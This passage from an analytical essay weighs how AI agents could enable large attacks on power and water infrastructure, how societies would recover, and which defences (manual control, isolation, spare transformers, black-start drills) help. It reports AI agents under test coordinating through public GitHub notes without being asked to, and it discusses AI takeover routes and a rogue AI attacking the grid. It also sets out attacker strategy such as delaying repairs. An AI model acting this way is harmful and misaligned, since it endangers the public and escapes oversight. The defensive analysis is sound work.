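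The test still favoured the model, because no security team was watching, a setup mistake gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. Despite its name, Zero Energy represents a company's network, so solving it does not show that a model could run or break a substation. But hackers usually reach industrial equipment through a company's network, so the result matters to utilities. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

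There is less evidence about real equipment. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes tests in which Claude helped human hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In real attacks, AI has mostly helped people steal information. A hacker who used Claude against Mexican government bodies in the winter of 2025–26 also targeted the water utility in Monterrey, but the known damage was stolen data.

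### A hundred targets at once

If coordination limits a $100 billion attack, large teams of agents seem the obvious way to overcome that limit. Skilled people took a long time to prepare past attacks. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, puts the preparation at two years for Triton and more than six months for an attack in Ukraine. At $50 per run, agents could attack a hundred networks like Zero Energy on the same day for $5,000.

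Agents can also organise themselves, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. CyberScoop reported that, in an incident AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents under test sometimes collaborated by leaving each other public notes on the software site GitHub. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and disabled their providers' safeguards, so they had not escaped, but nobody had specifically prompted them to collaborate this way.

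Small gains in reliability would greatly raise the chance that an attack on many targets succeeds. Suppose the attackers must disable 40 of 100 targets and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of success at each target is 30%, the rate at which Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, the whole attack has about a 2% chance of success. Raising the chance at each target to 50% raises that figure to about 98%. A country could go from fairly safe to badly exposed within one or two generations of models, even if no single break-in looked much more impressive than before.

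The same arithmetic works against attackers who need secrecy. If one discovery warns everyone, and each of 100 intrusions has a 1% chance of being discovered before the strike, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 37%. If each has a 5% chance of discovery, it falls below 1%. Agents that finish in hours instead of months would give defenders less time to notice, but working fast also makes them easier to detect. AISI's early ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so they provide little evidence about whether agents can work quickly without being detected.

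Rehearsal would be harder for agents to speed up. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same simulated network twelve times, while real utilities differ in their equipment, wiring and habits, some of which nobody has written down. An attacker can't practise on another country's grid without risking discovery. Analysts later concluded that the hackers who struck Kyiv in 2016 had meant to cause lasting damage, but part of their software did not work. A hundred attacks would contain many untested parts like that one. Good simulations might reduce the problem, and agents could help to build them.

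AI will probably remove much of the limit that GovAI identified, a shortage of skilled people, because copies of a model can do their work. It may already have done so for a $10 billion attack by a capable state. Sustaining a blackout for a week, however, would depend on breaking heavy equipment or outwitting thousands of engineers who can disconnect their networks and drive to a substation, and no test so far has measured whether AI can do either.

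### What defenders gain from the same models

Electricity companies could use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about owners in general, and AISI's experience gives it some practical support. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of its research platform. The models helped staff find several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and the staff fixed them.

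*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a way of testing AI attackers and defenders together. The researchers found that their attacking agent could take over every professional-grade range they tried, so they added AI defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond to intruders during the attack. Both sides then benefit whenever the underlying models improve. This is a much better test than a range with no defenders, but defenders with equal access to AI may still be at a disadvantage, because they have to act on what the model finds and utilities patch slowly.

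CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American cyber defence, including recovery after an attack, but only if governments and companies get the tools to the organisations that need them. Large electricity companies can probably adopt these tools, but the small water utilities of most concern often have no full-time security staff to use them.

Time is short because attackers will not need access to the leading companies' models for long. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models now take four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent gains. If they do, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy.

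One expert on the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected large attacks by AI agents that "we probably can't fully stop", and compared them to earthquakes. People in earthquake zones prepare by building so that less falls down and by learning to rebuild well, rather than by trying to prevent the next earthquake.

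## Whether society would recover from a long loss of essential services

After an earthquake, people from undamaged places bring food, engineers and spare parts. An attack on infrastructure could cover a much larger area, and if it were worldwide, there would be no undamaged places to send help. Recovery would then depend on whether people could live on reserves of fuel, water, food and medicine until engineers restored power.

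### What runs out first

Petermann, Bradke and colleagues examined this question for the German parliament in *What happens during a blackout* (2011), by imagining a blackout that covers several German states for at least two weeks. Landline telephones stop at once because the equipment in people's homes needs mains power, and local exchanges soon fail too. Mobile phones stay charged for longer, but a surge of calls overloads most base stations within minutes, and others soon run out of backup power. The federal government's networks can generally run on generators for two or three days. Electric trains stop, and city roads jam with traffic.

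The table gives typical reserves for several services, though they vary a great deal from place to place.

| Service | What is left when the power fails | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments and cash machines | Nothing, unless the shop or bank has a generator | Cash that people already hold |
| Petrol and diesel | Whatever is in vehicles' tanks, since most filling stations can't pump | Generators at filling stations |
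| Mobile networks | Minutes to hours | Fuel deliveries to base stations |
| Tap water | Hours to a day or two, longer where it flows downhill | Generators for the pumps |
| Hospitals | Often one to four days of generator fuel | Fuel deliveries |
| Food in a city | About three days | Lorries, and fuel for them |

The figure for food comes from William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse. He told Congress in 2008 that the commission had estimated about three days, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

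Diesel is the most important reserve because it can replace grid electricity in most of these rows. But people would have to pump it, find out where it is needed and drive it there, all without telephones. Petermann and colleagues doubt that telephone companies could keep their networks running on diesel, because they would have thousands of batteries to recharge and tanks to refill.

*Millions of Americans Could Die*, an article by Graham and two colleagues in The National Interest, quotes the commission's estimates that people die after three or four days without water but usually survive one or two months without food. After two weeks without food they can do almost nothing, so repair crews would be unable to work long before most people had starved. Few people living near a river or pond would die of thirst, but many could catch diseases from the water once the sewage works had stopped.

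### How long repairs take

If the equipment is undamaged, operators can recover from even a complete shutdown with a black start, restarting the grid without outside electricity. They begin with a few generators that can start by themselves, often at hydroelectric dams. These power the pumps and fans that larger power stations need in order to start. Operators then reconnect customers a block at a time, keeping supply and demand equal, and join the separate areas.

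According to NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2025), Britain must, from 31 December 2026, be able to restore 60% of national electricity demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Professional Security reported that an earlier edition of the government's risk register allowed up to seven days for restoring power after a cyberattack. These times are close to the longest that a hospital's fuel tanks can last.

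Damage to large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, would take far longer to repair. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, reports in *Material and equipment unavailability* that the wait for a large transformer rose from one or two years before 2020 to more than five years in 2024.

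Most of that increase is time spent waiting in a queue, because demand has outgrown the factories' capacity. A country that lost three transformers could ask other buyers to let it go first, but that would be much harder if it had lost hundreds. If many countries lost hundreds at once, none of them would have transformers to spare.

A simple calculation shows when reserves run out before repairs finish. Suppose a hospital has enough diesel for R days and the repairs take T days. If deliveries replace a fraction f of the fuel it burns, its tank lasts R ÷ (1 − f) days. To stay open until the power returns, it needs

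f ≥ 1 − R ÷ T.

With four days of fuel, the hospital needs no deliveries during a two-day blackout. If a black start takes five days, deliveries must cover at least 20% of the fuel it burns. That rises to 87% for a month-long blackout and 99% for a year-long one. Closing half the wards could make the fuel last eight days, enough to get through the five-day blackout without deliveries, but the hospital would still need deliveries for 98% of its fuel over a year. Getting through the first week therefore depends on stocks, and after that nearly everything depends on whether someone can produce and deliver new supplies.

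Producing new supplies depends on other services. In Texas in 2021, power cuts stopped equipment that supplied natural gas, which left power stations short of fuel and made the blackout worse.

### Five outages and the help that ended them

| Outage | Scale | Duration | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | About 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to about four days for most | 246 officially, about 700 by one estimate | Warmer weather and the return of power stations |
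| Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 3.3 million people | Up to 11 months | About 3,000 | Crews, equipment and money from the mainland |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly 60 million people | Less than a day for most | At least eight | Hydroelectric and gas plants, and power from France and Morocco |
| Ukraine, since October 2022 | The whole country at times | Repeated cuts of hours to days | No reliable separate count | Local repairs, European electricity and donated equipment |
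| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | None confirmed | Staff who restarted machines by hand |

Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. The state came within five minutes of losing its whole grid, which operators prevented by cutting off power to customers. Restarting the grid after a total shutdown, known as a black start, might have been difficult, because nine of the 13 main generators that Texas had hired for that purpose had trouble at some point during the storm.

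The deaths in Puerto Rico included people killed by the hurricane itself. Researchers at George Washington University found 2,975 more deaths over the following five months than they would normally expect. The government had originally counted 64. The difference shows how many deaths a count of obvious victims can miss when people lose dialysis, oxygen or refrigeration for their insulin.

Petermann and colleagues thought it would be "almost impossible" to prevent the collapse of society in a prolonged blackout. Puerto Rico is evidence against this, because large parts of the island went without power for months and society did not collapse. But ships brought fuel, food and generators throughout, and more than 100,000 people could leave for the mainland.

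CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update after 78 minutes, but many of the Windows computers that had crashed could not receive the correction, so staff had to visit them one by one. Of the five episodes, this is the closest to a worldwide software attack. It was also an easy case, because the company knew exactly what had gone wrong, the electricity stayed on and nobody was trying to break the machines again.

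Peter Pry, who worked for Graham's commission, called the advantage of having unaffected neighbours the "edge effect". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005), he gives the example of Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which damaged eight Florida counties while the rest of the country could help. This advantage shrinks as the disaster area grows, because doubling the radius of a circular area quadruples the number of people who need help but only doubles the length of the border through which help arrives.

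If an attack disabled essential services worldwide, no unaffected region would be left to send help. The physicist Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, described Cold War studies of recovery from nuclear war in the House Small Business Committee's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999). In those studies, America remained stuck in the early 20th century until electrical equipment began to arrive from abroad. Even a worldwide attack would probably be uneven, though. Some countries would use different equipment, disconnect in time or recover in a week, and they could then help the others. An attack would have to prevent recovery nearly everywhere to remove this help permanently.

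### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

People who fear a long blackout often say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. The claim comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that damage electrical equipment. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the United States could produce one that reaches the whole country.

Wood gave the figure to a Senate subcommittee in March 2005. He said the effects could range from an ordinary blackout, with essentially no deaths, to a disaster that "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of the country's people. He also warned that experts had to extrapolate twice, from nuclear tests in the early 1960s to laboratory trials, and from the laboratory to a whole country. The commission's own, less exact estimate for a blackout of more than a year was tens of millions of deaths, and perhaps many more.

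In July 2008 Congressman Roscoe Bartlett told Graham about *One Second After*, a novel in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after such an attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, could survive in a basically rural economy.

The critic Gregory Kiley later claimed that the figure came from the novel. Pry called this "completely false" in *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (Washington Examiner, 2017) and quoted Graham's answer, but left out that Bartlett had been asking about the novel. Kiley was still wrong about the origin, because Wood had used the figure four years before the novel came out.

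James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, attributed the warning to a more official source, the commission's 2008 report. Power Magazine's *Expert* quotes his 2015 Senate testimony that the report briefly discussed two estimates of the share of the population that would die, two-thirds and 90%. But when Woolsey, Graham and Pry defended the warning in The National Interest, the passage they quoted from the report said only that "many people may ultimately die". They took the percentages from testimony to Congress.

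The percentages come from comparing today's population with an earlier one, so they depend mainly on which year one picks. According to the same article, the United States had 110 million people in 1922 and 50 million in 1882, against 330 million when the article was published. Returning to the 1922 or 1882 level would mean losing 67% or 85% of the population, respectively. Graham's 30 million is roughly the US population in 1860.

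That method is seriously flawed because the land could have fed more people than lived there in 1882. America was exporting wheat at the time, and its population was growing quickly. Wood had a better argument. In the late 19th century most people lived on farms and used horses and mules, while about 3% now feed everyone else with machines that need diesel. Without fuel, he said, the country would miss the harvest and starve the following winter.

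America would have large stocks of corn to draw on. On 1 September 2025, when stocks were near their lowest point of the year, farms and warehouses held about 1.5 billion bushels, or 39 million tonnes. That is enough calories for 340 million people for about six months. By December, after the harvest, the stock is usually around 12 billion bushels, which would last more than four years. Most of this corn is meant for animal feed and fuel, but people can eat it.

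The hard part would be moving the corn. Feeding everyone on it would take about 200,000 tonnes a day, or 10,000 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. If each lorry drove 1,000 miles and back, they would burn about 3 million gallons of diesel a day, around 2% of normal American use. Stocks of diesel and similar fuels usually cover about a month of normal use, so at that rate they would last for years. A government would also need fuel for pumps, hospitals and tractors, and it would have to organise all this while cities ran out of food.

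The country might distribute food badly. The National Interest quotes the commission as saying that modern famines have happened despite huge relief efforts because the food could not reach the hungry. Still, for 90% of Americans to die, the country would have to fail for months to deliver food, a task that needs a small part of its lorries and fuel.

Graham also agreed with Bartlett that hardly any cars would work. The commission's 2008 report describes tests on 37 cars. The worst effect on running cars was that three engines stopped and had to be restarted. Bartlett was asking about a stronger pulse than the tests used, so they don't settle the question. In any case, a software attack wouldn't affect most lorries, except perhaps those that get updates over the internet.

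Other experts doubt that the blackout would last a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that a pulse would have only a marginal effect on bulk power transformers, according to Physics Today's *Senate panel explores the EMP threat*. An institute vice president told senators that the combined effects still needed study, and Graham disputed the finding. At the 2005 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Peter Fonash of the Department of Homeland Security expected the telephone network to be seriously disrupted but recover quickly.

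Puerto Rico's 2,975 excess deaths were 0.09% of its 3.3 million people. The same rate in the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths, compared with about 300 million at 90%. Without outside help the toll would be much higher than Puerto Rico's, and millions of deaths in a year-long national blackout are easy to believe, but the evidence for 90% is poor.

### Growing food without industry

Stored grain would feed survivors for a while, but they would eventually have to grow food with whatever fertiliser and machinery they could still make. American crop production got only about 20% of its energy from electricity in 2012, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021). But irrigation needs a steady supply of electricity, and so do the factories that make the fertiliser, pesticides and diesel that farms use.

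In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, some of them at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), estimated how much crop yields would fall. They built a statistical model of how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation, then reduced those inputs. In the model, yields are 15% to 37% lower in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers ration their remaining stocks of inputs. Once the stocks run out, yields are 35% to 48% lower than before the loss.

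If total crop calories fell by 48%, half of humanity would not necessarily starve. People eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat about 36%, and the rest goes mostly to fuel and other industrial uses. The 52% that remained would nearly match what people now eat directly, but farmers would have to stop feeding grain to animals almost at once, and people would have to waste less.

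Losses in some regions also differ widely from the global average. In the later phase, yields fall by up to 75% in parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas, while most African countries lose much less because their farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery. The world could therefore have almost enough food while people in Germany starved. To prevent this, ships would have to carry grain across oceans without the communications, payments and port equipment they normally rely on.

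The model assumes that farmers keep farming. It leaves out war and mass flight from the cities, and its predictions are unreliable for places where every farm now uses machines, because there are few nearby farms without machines to compare them with. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, and others have proposed ways to close the gap, such as planting more land and growing more beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil. Most of these methods are old, but few farmers in rich countries have practised them on a large scale.

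*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which the United States must feed itself without farming or foreign trade but still has its factories and power stations. The alternative foods it considers depend on industry that a successful infrastructure attack would disable, so good results would not apply to a long blackout.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

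Feeding people for a few years would not restore industry. In a 2020 essay on civilisational collapse, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez concluded that even very severe losses of population and infrastructure would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction. She expected survivors to live on remaining supplies while they learned to farm and fish. But survival would not guarantee industrial recovery, because a few million subsistence farmers could live for centuries without making an electrical transformer.

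The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic about rebuilding. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, leaving about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. The survivors would have domesticated crops, libraries, tools and plenty of refined metal, none of which the first farmers had, and they would know that electricity and vaccines were possible. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, where some power and tram services returned within days of the atomic bomb.

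Hiroshima's recovery showed determination, but it is a poor test of whether a society can recover without help, because the rest of Japan was still there. Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* combines research on the collapse of past societies with research on threats to humanity's whole future. History gives some encouragement. Greece lost writing around 1200 BC and went without it for about four centuries, but regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, so its recovery also depended partly on neighbours.

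MacAskill's main worry is fuel. Britain industrialised with coal that lay near the surface, and miners have already dug up much of the world's most accessible coal. Survivors who had lost modern mining equipment might struggle to reach the rest. This would slow rebuilding but probably not prevent it. Some steelworks in Brazil run on charcoal, existing dams could produce electricity for decades, and recycling steel from cars would take less energy than making it from ore.

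Loss of skills could be a greater problem. No single person knows how to make every part of a transformer, and those who know how to make individual parts live in different countries. Much of their knowledge is in computer files or has never been written down. The problem gets worse with time, because engineers may die before there is a factory in which to train their successors.

A software attack is one of the easier disasters to rebuild from because it would leave most factories, dams and books intact, and most engineers would survive at first. Survivors might restart one dam, use its power to run a workshop, and make parts there to repair the next dam. They would only need to make the replacement parts that kept their own machines running, without restoring the whole electricity grid or building advanced AI chips.

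The strongest argument that society would never recover therefore depends on several failures happening together. So many people would have to die in the first year that the necessary skills were lost, the remaining equipment would have to wear out before survivors could copy it, and no region, even a damaged one, could remain organised enough to help others. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the known effects of losing electricity don't make it likely unless something keeps interfering with repairs.

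### An attacker that keeps striking

Hurricanes don't come back to break a substation because engineers have repaired it, but an intelligent attacker might. Suppose an attacker disables ten substations a week. If there are enough crews and spare parts, the average number out of service will settle at

attacks per week × average weeks per repair.

If an attacker disables ten substations a week, about three will be down at any time when each repair takes two days, and 520 when each takes a year. If crews can finish only eight repairs a week, the backlog will grow by two every week for as long as the attack continues. An attacker could therefore do more damage by delaying repairs, perhaps by corrupting spare-parts records or misdirecting crews, than by breaking into more substations.

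The best real test is Ukraine, where Russia has attacked power stations and substations for more than four years, often hitting the same sites again and sometimes killing repair workers. In mid-2024 President Zelensky said the attacks had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, about half of what the country had needed at the previous winter's peak. People have lived with long power cuts and cold homes, but the grid and the government still function.

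In some ways Ukraine's crews have a harder job than the victims of rogue agents would, because software can't blow up a turbine hall and engineers can often stop a remote attack by unplugging a network. But Ukraine's crews have also had foreign help, which a worldwide attack could remove. Ukraine connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022 and could import about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Other countries have sent transformers, generators and air defences.

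An attacker could also target the organisations that direct repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may help both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. If an attack disables an energy ministry, for example, the country loses both its defence and part of its repair effort.

Several crises at once could have a similar effect without an attacker. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a scenario in which AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The harms interact, do much more damage together than they would separately, and lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales argues only that this scenario is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on cases where AI's benefits don't prevent it.

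His most relevant mechanism is exhaustion. At its worst, Covid left the British government and health service with little capacity for anything else. Repeated disasters could also wear people down until they stopped responding well. Disinformation would make it harder to agree on what had gone wrong, and rich people who could buy their own generators might have less reason to push for repairs.

The hospital example shows how one crisis could make another worse. With four days of fuel and a five-day repair, the hospital needed deliveries to cover 20% of the fuel it burned. A pandemic alone would require no emergency fuel, but if it keeps a third of the repair crews at home, the repair takes seven and a half days and deliveries must cover 47%. If the hospital is also full of patients and burns a third more fuel each day, its four-day supply lasts only three days and deliveries must cover 60%.

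Bales describes three routes to catastrophe: an extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control and an AI takeover. None of them requires an unrecoverable physical collapse. He thinks a takeover would be easier in a society already struggling with other crises, because a less capable AI could succeed and people would be slower to recognise the danger. A government that had run out of engineers might let AI agents direct repairs to the electricity grid, which could restore power sooner but would also give those agents control of the grid.

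## Infrastructure that can run and restart without its networks

A country that can restart its grid by hand would be under much less pressure to let AI agents run the repairs. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of preparation adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what it can do and who has it. They describe three types of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to do damage, and remedy limits the consequences of any damage. Their examples of remedy include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

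Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper, because limits on developers work less well when more people can build capable models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The researchers offer their scheme as an aid to brainstorming and don't say which measures work best.

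### Closing the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015 hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped servers that the companies needed for recovery and jammed a call centre so that customers couldn't report the blackout. According to SANS, crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. Everyone had power again within three to six hours, although the control software was still infected.

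Manual control makes two of the five conditions for a catastrophe harder to meet: persistence and a failure of recovery. Once the crew has disconnected a breaker from the network, an intruder in the control room can't reopen it.

The companies took much longer to recover than their customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the hackers had permanently disabled some of the devices that connect substations to the control room. Two months later the companies were still operating under constraints. If the hackers had struck again that winter, the crews would probably have had to restore power by hand again.

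SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by the same method. One problem is staff, because keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. The United States has roughly 70,000 substations, so staffing all of them would take nearly 300,000 people, and its electricity companies employ only about 400,000 in all jobs. Staffing the most important tenth would take about 30,000, which is possible if the utilities have trained them.

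Many of the operators who learned to run a grid without computers have retired or soon will. Their successors can't practise on manual controls that companies have removed. Brian Jackson of RAND similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that if engineers redesign a system so that it can't work at all without AI, a failure will be extremely difficult to fix. He wants operators to keep older or manual ways of working, though he accepts that these are less efficient and cost money to maintain.

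Dubber and Lazar also recommend manual overrides, paper copies of critical records, and signalling systems that don't use computers. They blame the shortage of such backups on cost and on overconfidence that defenders can keep intruders out. They don't want utilities to return to daily manual operation. But a fallback that nobody uses is hard to keep in working order, so utilities would need to run parts of their systems by hand occasionally, at some inconvenience.

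### Cutting the control network off

Many industrial control systems are easier to attack than they need to be. On 7 April 2026 six US agencies confirmed that Iranian hackers were exploiting internet-facing control devices at water, energy and government sites, causing some disruption and financial loss, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience*. Taking such devices off the internet is one of the cheapest ways to protect them.

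The US cybersecurity agency CISA began a more ambitious programme, CI Fortify, in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it advises utilities to prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". In July, CISA and its partners published detailed guidance on doing this, with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) in a leading role.

In the guidance, a control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks, and isolated if it keeps working after the operator disconnects it. A utility first lists the smallest set of systems it needs to serve critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases. It then maps every connection to those systems, builds in points where it can cut those connections, and tests cutting them.

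Disconnecting everything at the first sign of trouble would be expensive, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests doing it in stages. In its example, an imaginary electricity transmission company first stops staff from reaching the control systems from home, then from other computers on its premises. Next it disconnects the office network, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally everything else. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan.

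The tests matter because control systems often depend on the office network in ways that nobody remembers. They may get the time from it, or use it to check passwords. Cutting the connection could then cause the outage the utility wanted to prevent. The centre recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency.

Separation makes it harder for an intruder to gain access, and isolation makes it harder to persist because it cuts the intruder off from its instructions. Isolation works well against a human hacker abroad, but it would work less well against an agent that carried its own AI model and could keep going without instructions, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did on a single graphics processor. Few pumping stations have such a chip, and the risk that an agent could run on one is a good reason to keep AI hardware out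 of control networks.

Isolation also causes problems that grow with time. The disconnected systems miss software fixes, and outside experts can't see what is happening inside them. Staff carry files in on USB sticks, which is how Stuxnet probably reached Iran's centrifuges. A data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, can solve part of the problem if engineers install it correctly. Some utilities cover such a large area that they have to use telephone companies' networks. The centre advises them to encrypt everything they send and to treat those networks as hostile.

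Contracts and licences can also stop a customer from isolating its equipment. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, CISA has asked suppliers to identify terms that would do this. A utility should find out before an attack whether its software stops working without a connection to the manufacturer.

CI Fortify is advice, so a utility can ignore it, but some rules are binding. In June 2025 US regulators approved a standard that requires large electricity companies to monitor traffic inside their control networks, as well as at the edges. This should help them notice an intruder already inside, but they have several years to comply.

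### Designing out the worst damage

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, has a method called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. Engineers who use it assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get in, so they make the worst outcomes physically difficult instead of relying on software to keep intruders out.

Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists the method's four phases. The team first decides which events would do the most harm. It then studies all the systems and suppliers involved, works out how an attacker could cause each event, and finally changes the design to prevent the event or limit the damage.

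Suppose a waterworks adds a chemical that is safe in small amounts and poisonous in large ones. A stronger password makes the pump harder to reach, but a pump too small to deliver a poisonous dose protects people even if an attacker has every password. Similarly, a mechanical governor can stop a turbine from spinning too fast regardless of the commands its computer sends. These changes weaken the third condition, destructive capacity, and they protect equally well against hackers, misaligned AI and mistakes by tired employees.

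This measure best fits the uncertainty about AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict how clever the attacker will be. It does require engineers to think of the right consequences to guard against. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) also calls the process a "considerable undertaking", and the laboratory runs its most intensive version with organisations highly critical to national security. A small water company couldn't manage that, but it could copy the example of the smaller pump.

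### Islands and black starts

A grid can limit a cascading failure by splitting into islands, areas that generate their own electricity. During the 2003 blackout, power stations around Niagara Falls kept much of western New York supplied, and operators used that island to help restart the rest of the grid.

An electrical island has to balance supply and demand by itself. If a town normally uses 50 megawatts and its hydroelectric plant produces 20, operators must disconnect 60% of the demand at once or the whole town loses power. They can keep the hospital, waterworks and telephone exchange running if those buildings are wired to their own switches, which has to be done years earlier. Most rooftop solar panels switch off during a grid failure to protect repair crews, so owners need extra equipment to use them in a blackout.

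The Blue Lake Rancheria, a Native American reservation in northern California, built a small grid of this kind with solar panels and a battery for about $6 million. When the local utility shut off power in October 2019 to prevent wildfires, the reservation kept its power and supplied fuel, ice and other help to about 10,000 people, most of them from outside the reservation. A single grid like this can therefore help a whole district.

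Power islands, which can run without the wider grid, could also help a rogue AI. Many new data centres have their own power stations, which could keep it running during a blackout. That would remove one of the strongest reasons for an AI not to attack the grid.

Restarting a grid after a total loss of power is called a black start. The Pentagon's research agency spent four years working out how to do one while hackers are still attacking. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes an exercise in November 2018, part of a $77 million programme. The agency had built a small grid with live 13.2-kilovolt lines on Plum Island, off Long Island. In the scenario, parts of the country had been without power for a month and the backup batteries were flat. Two imaginary utilities had to restart the grid, and one of them also had to keep a derelict laboratory supplied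 no matter what. Inflatable figures driven by electric fans showed whether the laboratory had power.

*The Hail Mary Plan to Restart a Hacked US Electric Grid* (Newman, 2018) describes an exercise in which a utility restored power to a building by sending workers to flip switches, as in Ukraine. The organisers kept adding attacks, and at one point a cyberattack tripped all seven low-voltage substations and blacked out the grid, so the teams had to start again.

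By the seventh and last exercise, in October 2020, there were three utilities, and volunteers from real electricity companies and the National Guard, rather than the researchers, operated the new tools. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) calls the exercise proof that the tools can catch threats on the grid. But it doesn't give restoration times with and without the tools, so it doesn't show how much they would shorten a real blackout.

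The most useful lesson is that a hacked grid can give engineers false information. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, explained that it can show power at a substation that has none, and engineers may then leave a whole area dark because they see nothing to repair. The programme therefore developed independent ways to check the grid's state and emergency networks that intruders couldn't reach.

Engineers who lose their control software also have to model tens of thousands of points on the grid, which can take weeks, according to DARPA. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that does this modelling on an ordinary laptop in seconds or minutes. The program may do more to shorten a blackout than any improvement in catching hackers. But the laptop needs to be free of malware and have a recent copy of the grid's data on it.

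The Department of Energy took over the exercises, and utilities now practise on Plum Island every year. The latest exercise brought more than 300 people there for five days and included attacks that ranged from noisy and amateurish to stealthy and expert (Huffman, 2026, *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*). A team of human experts prepared those attacks over several months. A swarm of AI agents could change its plan every hour, so the exercises would test the AI scenario better if the organisers let a swarm carry out an attack.

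### Spare transformers and working radios

None of these exercises helps if the large transformers are broken. Buying spares early, at several million dollars each, would avoid the long wait for new ones. GovAI's estimates imply that a blackout costs $143 per person per day, so a $10 million spare would pay for itself if it prevented one day of blackout for 100,000 people.

A spare with the wrong voltage is useless, though. Companies can share spares with others that use the same type, and American utilities have had such a scheme since 2006, but the scheme could not replace hundreds of units lost at once.

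Spares also have to reach the site. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security tested a transformer in three parts that lorries could carry. Crews took it from St Louis to Houston and had it working in less than a week. More standard designs like this would make a national reserve much more practical. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend keeping spares of the small electronic devices that the hackers ruined in Ukraine. These are far cheaper and easier to store than transformers.

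Repair crews need to talk to each other while the telephones are down. California requires mobile phone companies to provide 72 hours of backup power in areas with a high risk of wildfire. That is enough for most storms, but a black start could take longer. Shortwave radio needs only a battery and an aerial at each end and can reach other continents, because the upper atmosphere reflects the signal. It carries very little information, so dispatchers would have to send short messages instead of maps and diagrams.

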